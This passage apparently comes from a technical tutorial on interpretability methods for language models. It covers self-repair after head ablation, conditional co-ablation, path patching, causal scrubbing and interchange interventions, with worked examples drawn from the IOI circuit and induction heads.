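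A gap between the two scores is a reason to look for redundancy, but it does not show which components can replace one another. The four backup heads in the table all had smaller effects under noising than under denoising, as inputs to an OR gate would. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads first, the noising effects of three of the four changed by at most 0.02. Another backup head, L10H2, had only a small gap, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same ablation. The interaction measures how much a head depends on the rest of the model as a whole, which can be quite different from how much it depends on one particular group.

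The counterfactual prompt also affects the size of the gap. The rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.51 when the counterfactual used three different names and 0.92 when it swapped the two names. Similar prompts change every activation less, which limits how much the activations can interact. Despite the higher correlation, noising with swapped names missed all four induction heads, ranking them outside the top 26, presumably because a name still repeats in both prompts.

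### Self-repair

Two components may supply the same information all the time, or one may change its output only when the other fails. Researchers use the term self-repair for later components compensating for an ablated one. To measure it, they compare the change in the answer's logit with the change in the component's direct effect, which is the amount that the component itself adds to that logit:

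self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with activations from other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer. On one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

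Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. But almost all of that compensation came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

This reduced suppression differs from a backup taking over. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, although no component has taken over the head's role. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, while the direct effect overstates it.

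### How much of the repair is normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text after much smaller interventions. They used resampling to ablate single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They ran the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

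Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token even for a single head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

Part of this repair needs no other component to respond. The rescaling just before the logits divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to its length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Let S be the scale in the clean run and S′ the scale in the ablated run. If no later attention or MLP layer can respond, then

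change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalisation alone produces a self-repair of 0.19.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. In places they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. Because heads are often only partly repaired, the remaining 70% of the direct effect is not the share that other components restore.

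Later heads and MLP neurons account for much of the rest. In Llama 7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia 160M, the responsible neurons differed between prompts, and no single neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of tokens.

In the IOI circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much the ablation effects of eight known backup heads grew after removing three Name Mover Heads. With the normalisation scales held at their clean values, 81% of that growth remained, so normalisation was a minor part of the circuit's backup response.

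### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

The growth in a head's effect can also be used to search for unknown backups. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three Name Mover Heads, and then measures every other head u twice:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in the logits.
2. Ablate S, then ablate S and u together, and record the further change caused by u.
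3. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 2, and rank the heads by the result.

If z is the vector of clean logits and a subscript lists the ablated heads, the score is

score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S,u}) − size(z − z_u)

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this variance, as it should, because it doesn't change the model's probabilities either.

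The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the primary set is present. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal of S gave an AUROC of 0.758 for picking out the known backups. Ranking them by growth gave 0.941. The advantage over ordinary single-head ablation held for four replacement values:

| Ranking method (AUROC) | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Random, matched mean and variance |
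|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads besides the three primary ones. Conditional co-ablation needs 283 evaluations besides the clean run: one for each candidate alone, one for S alone, and one for each candidate together with S. Single-head ablation needs 141, about half as many. Testing every pair among all 144 heads would take 10,296 evaluations and could still miss a backup that responds only when three heads are ablated together.

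Despite the high AUROC, the top eight heads under zero ablation included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included about six. The list of known backups may be incomplete, so some of the other top-ranked heads could also compensate.

The benchmark also favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the Name Mover Heads. To check this, the researchers built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that set, compared with 0.444 for single-head ablation.

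A simpler method came close on the original benchmark without any ablation. It ranked heads by how strongly their output sizes correlated with those of the Name Mover Heads in the intact model, and reached an AUROC of 0.93. But the two methods selected different heads. The researchers removed each method's top eight together with the Name Mover Heads, and compared the resulting logit differences with those after removing the known backups. The average discrepancy was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for the correlation method and 1.24 for random heads. This supports the conditional method, though its lead over random heads is modest.

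The researcher must also supply the right primary set. In the paper, the AUROC fell to about 0.40 with other sets of three heads matched for depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. A researcher who doesn't yet know any of the primary heads has to find them by another method first.

### A real function or a reaction to an unnatural state

Heads aren't ablated in a deployed model, so it is not obvious why the model would have backups for them. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause, since it encourages redundancy. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair although it was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't required, but it could still contribute in other models, so this result doesn't disprove the explanation, as McGrath and colleagues say it does. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would make robustness useful.

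Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting the model in a state it was not trained for. For example, the amplification from normalisation follows from the arithmetic and would occur even if no component had learned to compensate. They also discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the current guess and several heads can do the same job. An early head usually does the job first, but if that head fails, a later one does it because it is still undone. Compensation would then come from ordinary computation, even if training never selected it as protection against damage.

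Some of their evidence supports this hypothesis. When they fed the output of certain heads back into those heads' own input, the heads contributed less, as if the job were already done. More importantly, the backup heads from the IOI circuit sometimes move names in ordinary text, without ablation. But induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis cannot describe every head.

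Several tests can help separate a learned response from an artefact:

| Test | What a learned response predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find ordinary prompts where the primary head is weak | The backup contributes more on those prompts | IOI backups do move names in some ordinary text, but this does not establish that they respond to the primary head's weakness |
| Hold the normalisation scale fixed | Most of the response remains | IOI backups kept 81% of their growth |
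| Remove other heads that cause similar damage | The same backups do not respond | AUROC fell to about 0.40 |
| Weaken the primary heads gradually | The response begins with small changes | The size of the backups' output rose by 4% at a quarter strength and 15% after full removal |
| Hold the backups at their intact outputs after removing the primary heads | The behaviour gets worse | The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 |

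The last four results, all from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, are good evidence that the IOI backups respond specifically to the loss of the Name Mover Heads and help preserve the answer. They are weaker evidence about why the backups respond, because an accidental response could also be specific, gradual and helpful. The test on ordinary prompts is the most informative because it doesn't put the model in an artificial state. A convincing version would match prompts for difficulty and topic, then check whether the backup's contribution rises as the primary head's natural contribution falls.

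### When to ablate sets

Ablating one component at a time gives a good account of a behaviour if no other component supplies or takes over the same function, and if the effects of separate components roughly add. The IOI circuit violates both assumptions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports these drops from an intact logit difference of 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
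|---|---|---|
| Three Name Mover Heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the three Name Mover Heads or their backups has little effect on the logit difference, but removing both reduces it by about half. Ablating a set of components can reveal redundancy only if the set includes the substitutes. Testing only the three Name Mover Heads together would have given an additive result, wrongly suggesting that they had no backups.

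Single-component ablation is still a sensible first step. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so if later components restore 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% may still stand out. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, which helps the main ones remain identifiable when compensation reduces their scores by a fraction. Ablation is most likely to misclassify components near the threshold for inclusion and those whose backups replace them almost perfectly.

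Researchers should ablate several components together when one has a large direct effect but little ablation effect, when denoising has a much larger effect than noising, or when several heads appear to do the same job. They should also do this before claiming that a behaviour does not depend on a component's function, because ablating one component alone may have no effect if another takes over.

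Larger sets need controls too, since ablating more components does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with their counterfactual activations lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was replaced. A researcher should report the separate effects alongside the joint one, in addition to the usual comparison with random sets.

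## Mediation along a path: path patching

Ablating several heads together can show that they share a function, but not how they pass information to one another. In GPT-2 small, overwriting the S-Inhibition Heads makes the model much worse at the IOI task. These heads might lower the logit of "John" directly, or they might change which name the later Name Mover Heads attend to. Path patching can distinguish the two because it overwrites what a component sends along chosen connections and keeps the original values on its other connections.

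### Total, direct and indirect effects

Path patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may also affect the disease, so the drug can act on the disease directly or through the aspirin.

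Let x be 1 if a patient receives the drug and 0 if not. Let Z(x) be the aspirin the patient then takes, and Y(x, z) the outcome. Then

total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

For the direct effect, the patient receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't receive the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would with it. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined this direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later renamed it.

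The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but not in general. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The patient recovers with both, so the total effect is 1. Neither the drug nor the aspirin helps alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both 0. The difference of 1 is due to the interaction between the drug and the aspirin, and the same kind of interaction makes noising and denoising give different results.

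A researcher can run the same network on two inputs, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in language models. For example, after the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative increase in this ratio, which is about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron its value from the "man" prompt. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt.

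The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the models are nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer an explanation for the attention heads. They prove that the interaction, which is the gap between the total effect and the sum of the other two, is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of input moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. Vig and colleagues changed only one pronoun in their prompts for attention heads, so the first two quantities were small.

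The names of these effects vary too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" only for the noising effect and call the denoising effect "pure". Under Pearl's definition, both are natural indirect effects, apart from the sign, with different prompts as the baseline.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Activation patching measures an indirect effect with the patched component as the mediator. But it changes the component's output everywhere that output is used, so the result combines the effects of every path from the component to the output. A head in layer 7 can affect the logits through the residual stream alone, through the MLP layers, or by changing what the heads in layers 8 to 11 attend to and copy. If one path adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, patching the head has no net effect even though both paths matter.

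Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of later heads, or the final residual stream. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again, giving the sender its counterfactual output and freezing every other head at its clean output. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
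3. During this run, record the value that the receiver computes from the altered residual stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute.

The sender's effect through that receiver is the change in logit difference from the unmodified model to the last run. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 prompt pairs. They started with the logits as the receiver, then used the heads they found as the next receivers, working back towards the input.

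| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Name in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Name Mover Heads |
| Final residual stream, opposite sign | L10H7, L11H10 | Negative Name Mover Heads |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-Inhibition Heads |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | Two heads that attend to the first "John", and two that attend to the token after it | Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads |
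| Keys of the Induction Heads, at the token after the first "John" | L2H2, L4H11 | Previous Token Heads |

As the third row shows, overwriting only what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads' queries substantially lowers the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-Inhibition Heads at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads therefore work at least partly by shifting the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name.

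Wang and colleagues did not trace the Name Mover Heads' keys and values in the same way. They reasoned that the values simply copy names, and that "Mary" appears too early in the prompt for its key to hold much information about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but the circuit would omit any unexpected route through the keys.

### What freezing assumes

Wang and colleagues froze the other heads, which excluded every route on which another head relays the sender's information to the receiver. They didn't freeze the MLP layers, so their "direct" effect includes whatever those layers do with the sender's output. Studies of self-repair define the direct effect more narrowly, as only what the component itself adds to a logit.

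Researchers still differ on what to freeze. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) freezes every component off the tested path. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) instead patches the sender, lets the rest of the model respond, and copies only the receiver's new activation into another clean run. It calls this "total-effect" path patching.

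Suppose patching lowers a sender's output by 1, an intermediate head copies that output, and the receiver adds the copy to the original. If the intermediate head is frozen, the receiver's value falls by 1, which is the sender's direct effect. If the intermediate head can respond, the receiver's value falls by 2, which is the sender's total effect on the receiver. If a paper describes its method only as "path patching", readers can't tell which effect its results show.

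Freezing also prevents other heads from compensating. If a researcher patches a Name Mover Head's direct path to the logits, the backup heads stay at their clean outputs, so the measured effect may be much larger than the effect of ablating the head. The result helps show what the head contributes, but it poorly predicts what would happen if the head were removed. Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching to study the content of the S-Inhibition Heads' signal, because the later Name Mover Heads respond to the earlier ones and freezing would have hidden this.

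### Testing a whole set of paths

Many hypotheses involve more than one connection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to any set of paths from input to output. The researcher states which paths are important for a behaviour, and the test removes the contribution of all the others.

Paths share components, so changing the input to one path would normally change the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore rewrite the network as a tree. Wherever a component's output goes to two places, they make a separate copy of that component, and of everything before it, for each destination. They repeat this until every path starts from its own copy of the input. If all the copies receive the same input, the tree computes exactly what the original network does.

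The researcher then gives the clean input x to the important paths and the counterfactual input x′ to the rest. Let G(x) be the original output, G_H(x, x′) the output under hypothesis H, and δ a measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is

AUE = E[δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))]

It is zero if replacing the supposedly unimportant inputs never changes the output. To put it on a scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the difference when every path receives the counterfactual input:

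ATE = E[δ(G(x), G(x′))]

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The proportion is 100% if the hypothesis includes every path, and it can be negative if replacing some of the inputs does more damage than replacing all of them. When δ is a difference in loss and the model is usually right with high confidence, the counterfactual input produces a very large loss, and dividing by it can bring the proportion close to 100% for almost any hypothesis, even a poor one.

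Pearl had defined the effect along a set of paths similarly, by choosing for each variable which inputs respond to the change and which keep their reference values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their patched output is a deterministic version of this path-specific effect.

### A worked example

Take a network with two layers and a skip connection around each, like a transformer's residual stream:

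A = f₀(x) + x

y = f₁(A) + A

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = 3z, with a clean input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. On the clean input, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Rewriting the network as a tree gives each of its four paths a separate input:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀ = 6x₃ + 3x₂ + 2x₁ + x₀

| Path | Drop in output when only this path receives 0 |
|---|---|
| x → f₀ → f₁ → y | 6 |
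| x → f₁ → y | 3 |
| x → f₀ → y | 2 |
| x → y | 1 |

Overwriting all of f₀ with its counterfactual value lowers the output by 8. Path patching splits this drop into 6 through f₁ and 2 directly. The hypothesis that the path through both layers is unimportant has an AUE of 6, using the absolute difference as δ. The ATE is 12, so the hypothesis explains 50% of the total effect.

The four effects add up to 12 only because both layers are linear. Now let f₁(z) = max(0, z − 2), which outputs zero until its input exceeds 2. On the clean input, f₁ receives 2 from f₀ and 1 from the skip connection, so it outputs 1 and the network outputs 4.

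| Paths into f₁ that receive 0 | Input to f₁ | Output of f₁ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | – |
| From f₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From the skip connection | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each path has an effect of 1, but the two together also have an effect of 1. The effects of individual paths therefore need not add up to the component's total effect. The hypothesis that one of these paths is unimportant scores 75%, and so does the hypothesis that both are.

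The table also contains mixed states that neither original input produces. On those inputs, f₁ receives only 0 or 3, but the separate path effects depend on its outputs for 1 and 2. Path patching assumes that later components handle such mixtures of clean and counterfactual information normally, which may not be true in a trained network.

Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the list of important paths is complete, because the AUE tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an output by majority vote. If there are five, any three produce the right output whatever the other two do, so a hypothesis that names only three has an AUE of zero.

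### The induction-head experiment

Induction heads help a model continue the pattern "A B … A" with "B". In the standard explanation, a head in an earlier layer attends from "B" to the token before it and records at "B" that the previous token was "A". At the second "A", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "B" and copies it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of two induction heads' effect this explains. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. It was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out texts and measured the absolute change in the loss on each token. Treating every path through the two heads as unimportant changed the loss by 0.702 on average, which they defined as 0% explained.

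They started with a separate hypothesis for each input to the induction heads:

- The value depends only on the token at "B", through the skip connection.
- The query depends only on the current token, also through the skip connection.
- The key depends only on the output of the previous-token head.

These explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% respectively. Each of these tests is easier than testing the full explanation because it restricts only one of the three inputs. The full explanation, which restricts all three at once, explained only 28.2%.

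The first revision let information about the same tokens take more paths. Several heads in the first layer attend partly to their own position, so their output includes a transformed copy of the current token. An induction head could learn to read this copy as well as the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added the eight paths through first-layer heads to the query hypothesis, and eight more to the value hypothesis. To test the new query hypothesis, they computed the query on a spliced text, with the last token from the clean text and the earlier ones from the counterfactual text. For the key, they allowed every first-layer head to carry information about the token before "B", but nothing earlier.

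| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Same tokens, more routes | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The key's score hardly improved, which suggested that the key also used earlier tokens. One first-layer head did attend to several recent tokens, so the model might be matching sequences longer than a single "A". Allowing the query and key to use three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%.

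To find what was still missing, they looked at individual tokens where patching raised or lowered the loss. One of the two heads, L1H5, also seemed to promote words that tend to recur in a text, such as names, even when the preceding words didn't match, a behaviour they called "parroting". Tests on selected tokens gave stronger evidence for this. The three-token hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect where induction should help, but only about 46% where an uncommon token repeated. Parroting requires the head to recognise the token it is about to copy, so they let L1H5's key depend on that token too. The final hypothesis explained 73.5%.

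This is good evidence that the standard explanation was incomplete for these two heads. The gain from 28.2% to 73.5% is weaker evidence of better understanding, because each revision mostly allowed more information through, and a hypothesis that allowed everything through would score 100%. The later hypotheses are still useful because they are fairly specific and other experiments can test them. The remaining 26.5% corresponds to an average change in loss of about 0.19 per token.

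### Choosing the graph and the counterfactual input

The paths in a model depend on how the researcher draws its graph. If the graph treats an attention layer as one component, the researcher cannot test hypotheses that distinguish its heads. Separating token positions, as in the induction experiment, lets the researcher specify which words matter as well as which heads. A finer graph allows more precise claims but contains many more paths.

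The counterfactual inputs determine what information the test removes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model usually continues with another number. They patched heads with activations either from a prompt containing a different number or from a run with noise added to the number's token vector, and compared the results.

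| Head changed | Probability of a number, noise | Probability of a number, different number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The noise affects heads L5H6 and L6H1, but substituting another number does not. This fits the researchers' guess that the two heads help the model recognise that the previous token is a number, without determining which number comes next. A researcher interested only in the choice of number should use the number substitution, which leaves these heads out of the circuit.

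When several paths are unimportant, the experimenter must also decide whether to give them all the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend doing so. Suppose three components compute the same function, which outputs only 4 or 6, and the next layer averages them. One shared counterfactual input gives an average of 4 or 6, as in an ordinary run. Three separate inputs might give 4, 4 and 6, with an average of about 4.7, which the next layer has never received.

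Paths can also cancel when their replacement values come from the same input. If a skip connection carries x and a layer adds −x, replacing either one alone changes the sum, but replacing both with values from the same input leaves it at zero. The two paths are unimportant as a pair, but only on inputs where they cancel. More generally, a low AUE on one set of prompts does not imply a low AUE on a broader set.

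### Causal scrubbing: testing what a path carries

Path patching can show that a connection matters without identifying the information it carries. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to find that the S-Inhibition Heads mainly send the position of the first "John". They made prompts that separately changed the repeated name and its position, and patched in the heads' outputs from these prompts. The resulting logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal.

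*Causal scrubbing* is a more general test. It starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what feature each one represents, then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis permits. For example, if a component only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Inputs that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant come from random examples.

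The procedure works backwards from the output. At each important component, it picks another example with the same value of the claimed feature, then does the same for the components that feed into it. One run can therefore combine activations from many examples. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same on average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as the special case with no claim about features, so each important path keeps its clean input. Path patching takes less compute because each test needs only two inputs.

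The results reflect this extra strictness. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, hypotheses about parts of the mechanism recovered 84% and 88% of performance, while a combined, more specific hypothesis recovered 72%. On induction, the standard explanation recovered 35% and a revised one recovered 86%. The induction figures aren't directly comparable with those from path patching because they come from a subset of tokens where induction is likely to help.

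Causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data, since exchanging examples that agree on one also preserves the other. It also works poorly for very specific features, because the dataset may not contain a second example that matches. Finally, an incomplete hypothesis can pass the test. If a researcher leaves out components that suppress the right answer, scrubbing them may improve performance and offset a loss elsewhere.

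In a later comment on the post, one of its authors called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution but wrote that it had mainly produced negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. The author suspected that others hadn't adopted it partly because it makes explanations look bad. Someone replied that it had been used successfully on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic. Low scores are a reason to take the test seriously, but you can't tell from a low score whether an explanation is mostly wrong or omits many small details.

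### When path patching is worth its cost

Path patching is most useful when two explanations involve the same components but connect them differently, as with the S-Inhibition Heads. It is unnecessary for testing only whether a component matters. It is the wrong method for predicting the effect of deleting a component, because the deletion could also change what the rest of the model computes.

Testing every path is impossible in practice. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths in total, even without separating token positions or the heads' queries, keys and values.

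Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for individual paths by starting at the logits and extending a path only while its effect exceeds a threshold. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the known circuit's components but only 47.6% of its connections. It did poorly on Qwen 2.5, a model with more layers, and the computation it needed grew exponentially as they lowered the threshold. It also assumes that a longer path matters no more than the partial path it extends. If two extensions of the same partial path contribute +5 and −5, the partial path may appear to have no effect, and the search will discard both extensions.

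Path patching takes less compute if the components are narrowed down first. *APP* (2025) does this automatically by pruning heads for the task before path patching. A researcher can also start with activation patching and then test connections only among the leading candidates. With 26 heads there are at most 325 pairs, far fewer than among all 144. The first stage should include denoising or joint ablation as well as single ablations, because a backup head missed at this stage will not appear in any path tested later.

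## Interchange interventions: testing a proposed algorithm

Researchers can use interchange interventions to test what an activation represents, not only which components use it. They write down an algorithm for the task and guess which activation holds the value of one of its variables. If the guess is right, copying that activation from one run into another should change the network's output exactly as changing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

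An interchange intervention performs the same operation as activation patching but has a stricter standard for success. Any sizeable change in the output is evidence that a component matters, whereas an activation plays the role of a particular variable only if patching it produces the output that the algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing tests similar hypotheses with swaps that should leave performance unchanged if the hypothesis is correct.

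### The addition example

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The test runs the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and replaces some of its activations with those from a source input, such as (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the source input, which gives S = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input with S set to 9. Since c is still 3, the output is 12.
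3. Run the network on the source input and save the activation that might hold S.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite that activation with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.

The network passes if it outputs 12. Without the swap it outputs 6 on the base input and 15 on the source input, so it is unlikely to output 12 by accident. An output of 6 would suggest that the activation has no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that it carries the whole answer.

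This pair is still a weak test, because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. If the activation held b + c instead of a + b, the network would output 1 + 11 = 12 and pass. A source with less regular numbers separates the possibilities:

| What the activation supplies | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
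| a | 9 | 15 |
| b | 9 | 24 |
| c | 9 | 43 |
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 52 |
| b + c | 12 | 61 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 70 |

Even an output of 33 doesn't show that the network has already added a and b. The output would also be 33 if the activation stored the two numbers separately and a later layer added them.

### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues develop the theory of causal abstraction for neural networks, which turns this test into a general condition. The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing them from one another. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of activations and a function that converts their values into a value of that variable. Activations that don't correspond to anything in the algorithm go into a leftover group.

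Let τ apply all these functions at once, and let ω convert an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself say where the network represents each variable. Assigning separate groups of activations to the variables adds that information.

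The researcher has to choose the groups, but the inputs then determine the conversion functions for internal variables. For example, the activation the network produces on (4, 5, 6) must map to S = 9. If two inputs with different values of S produce the same activation, the alignment fails.

The condition is all or nothing, and a trained network may satisfy it only approximately. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree. For N sampled swaps,

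IIA = (1/N) Σₙ 1[network's output after swap n = algorithm's output after swap n]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

For a very small task, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues did this for "hierarchical equality", where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. On the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is false. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. Copying that result into the base run makes both pairs count as mismatched, so the answer should become true.

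With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations for swapping one variable and 81³ = 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. The network matched the algorithm on all of them, as expected, because Geiger and colleagues had set its weights by hand to implement the algorithm. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its IIA is an estimate from a sample.

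### Variables that the output ignores

Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition also computes D = a − b but never uses it. Setting D to its value from the source leaves the algorithm's output at 6, so the network passes if its output stays at 6. Any activation that has no effect on the output will always pass this test, even if the network never computes D. A probe might still find D, but an interchange intervention can test a variable only through its effect on the output.

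A variable that matters for only some pairs causes a milder version of the problem. If the network solves the task and the swap should change the answer in half of the pairs, an activation that has no effect on the output still gets an IIA of 50%. Researchers can avoid this by reporting IIA separately for the pairs where the predicted output differs from the base output.

### Distributed alignment search

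Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables, so there may be no separate group of neurons to swap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an example in which researchers trained a network on hierarchical equality instead of setting its weights by hand. No set of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but the researchers found a match after rotating a layer's activations.

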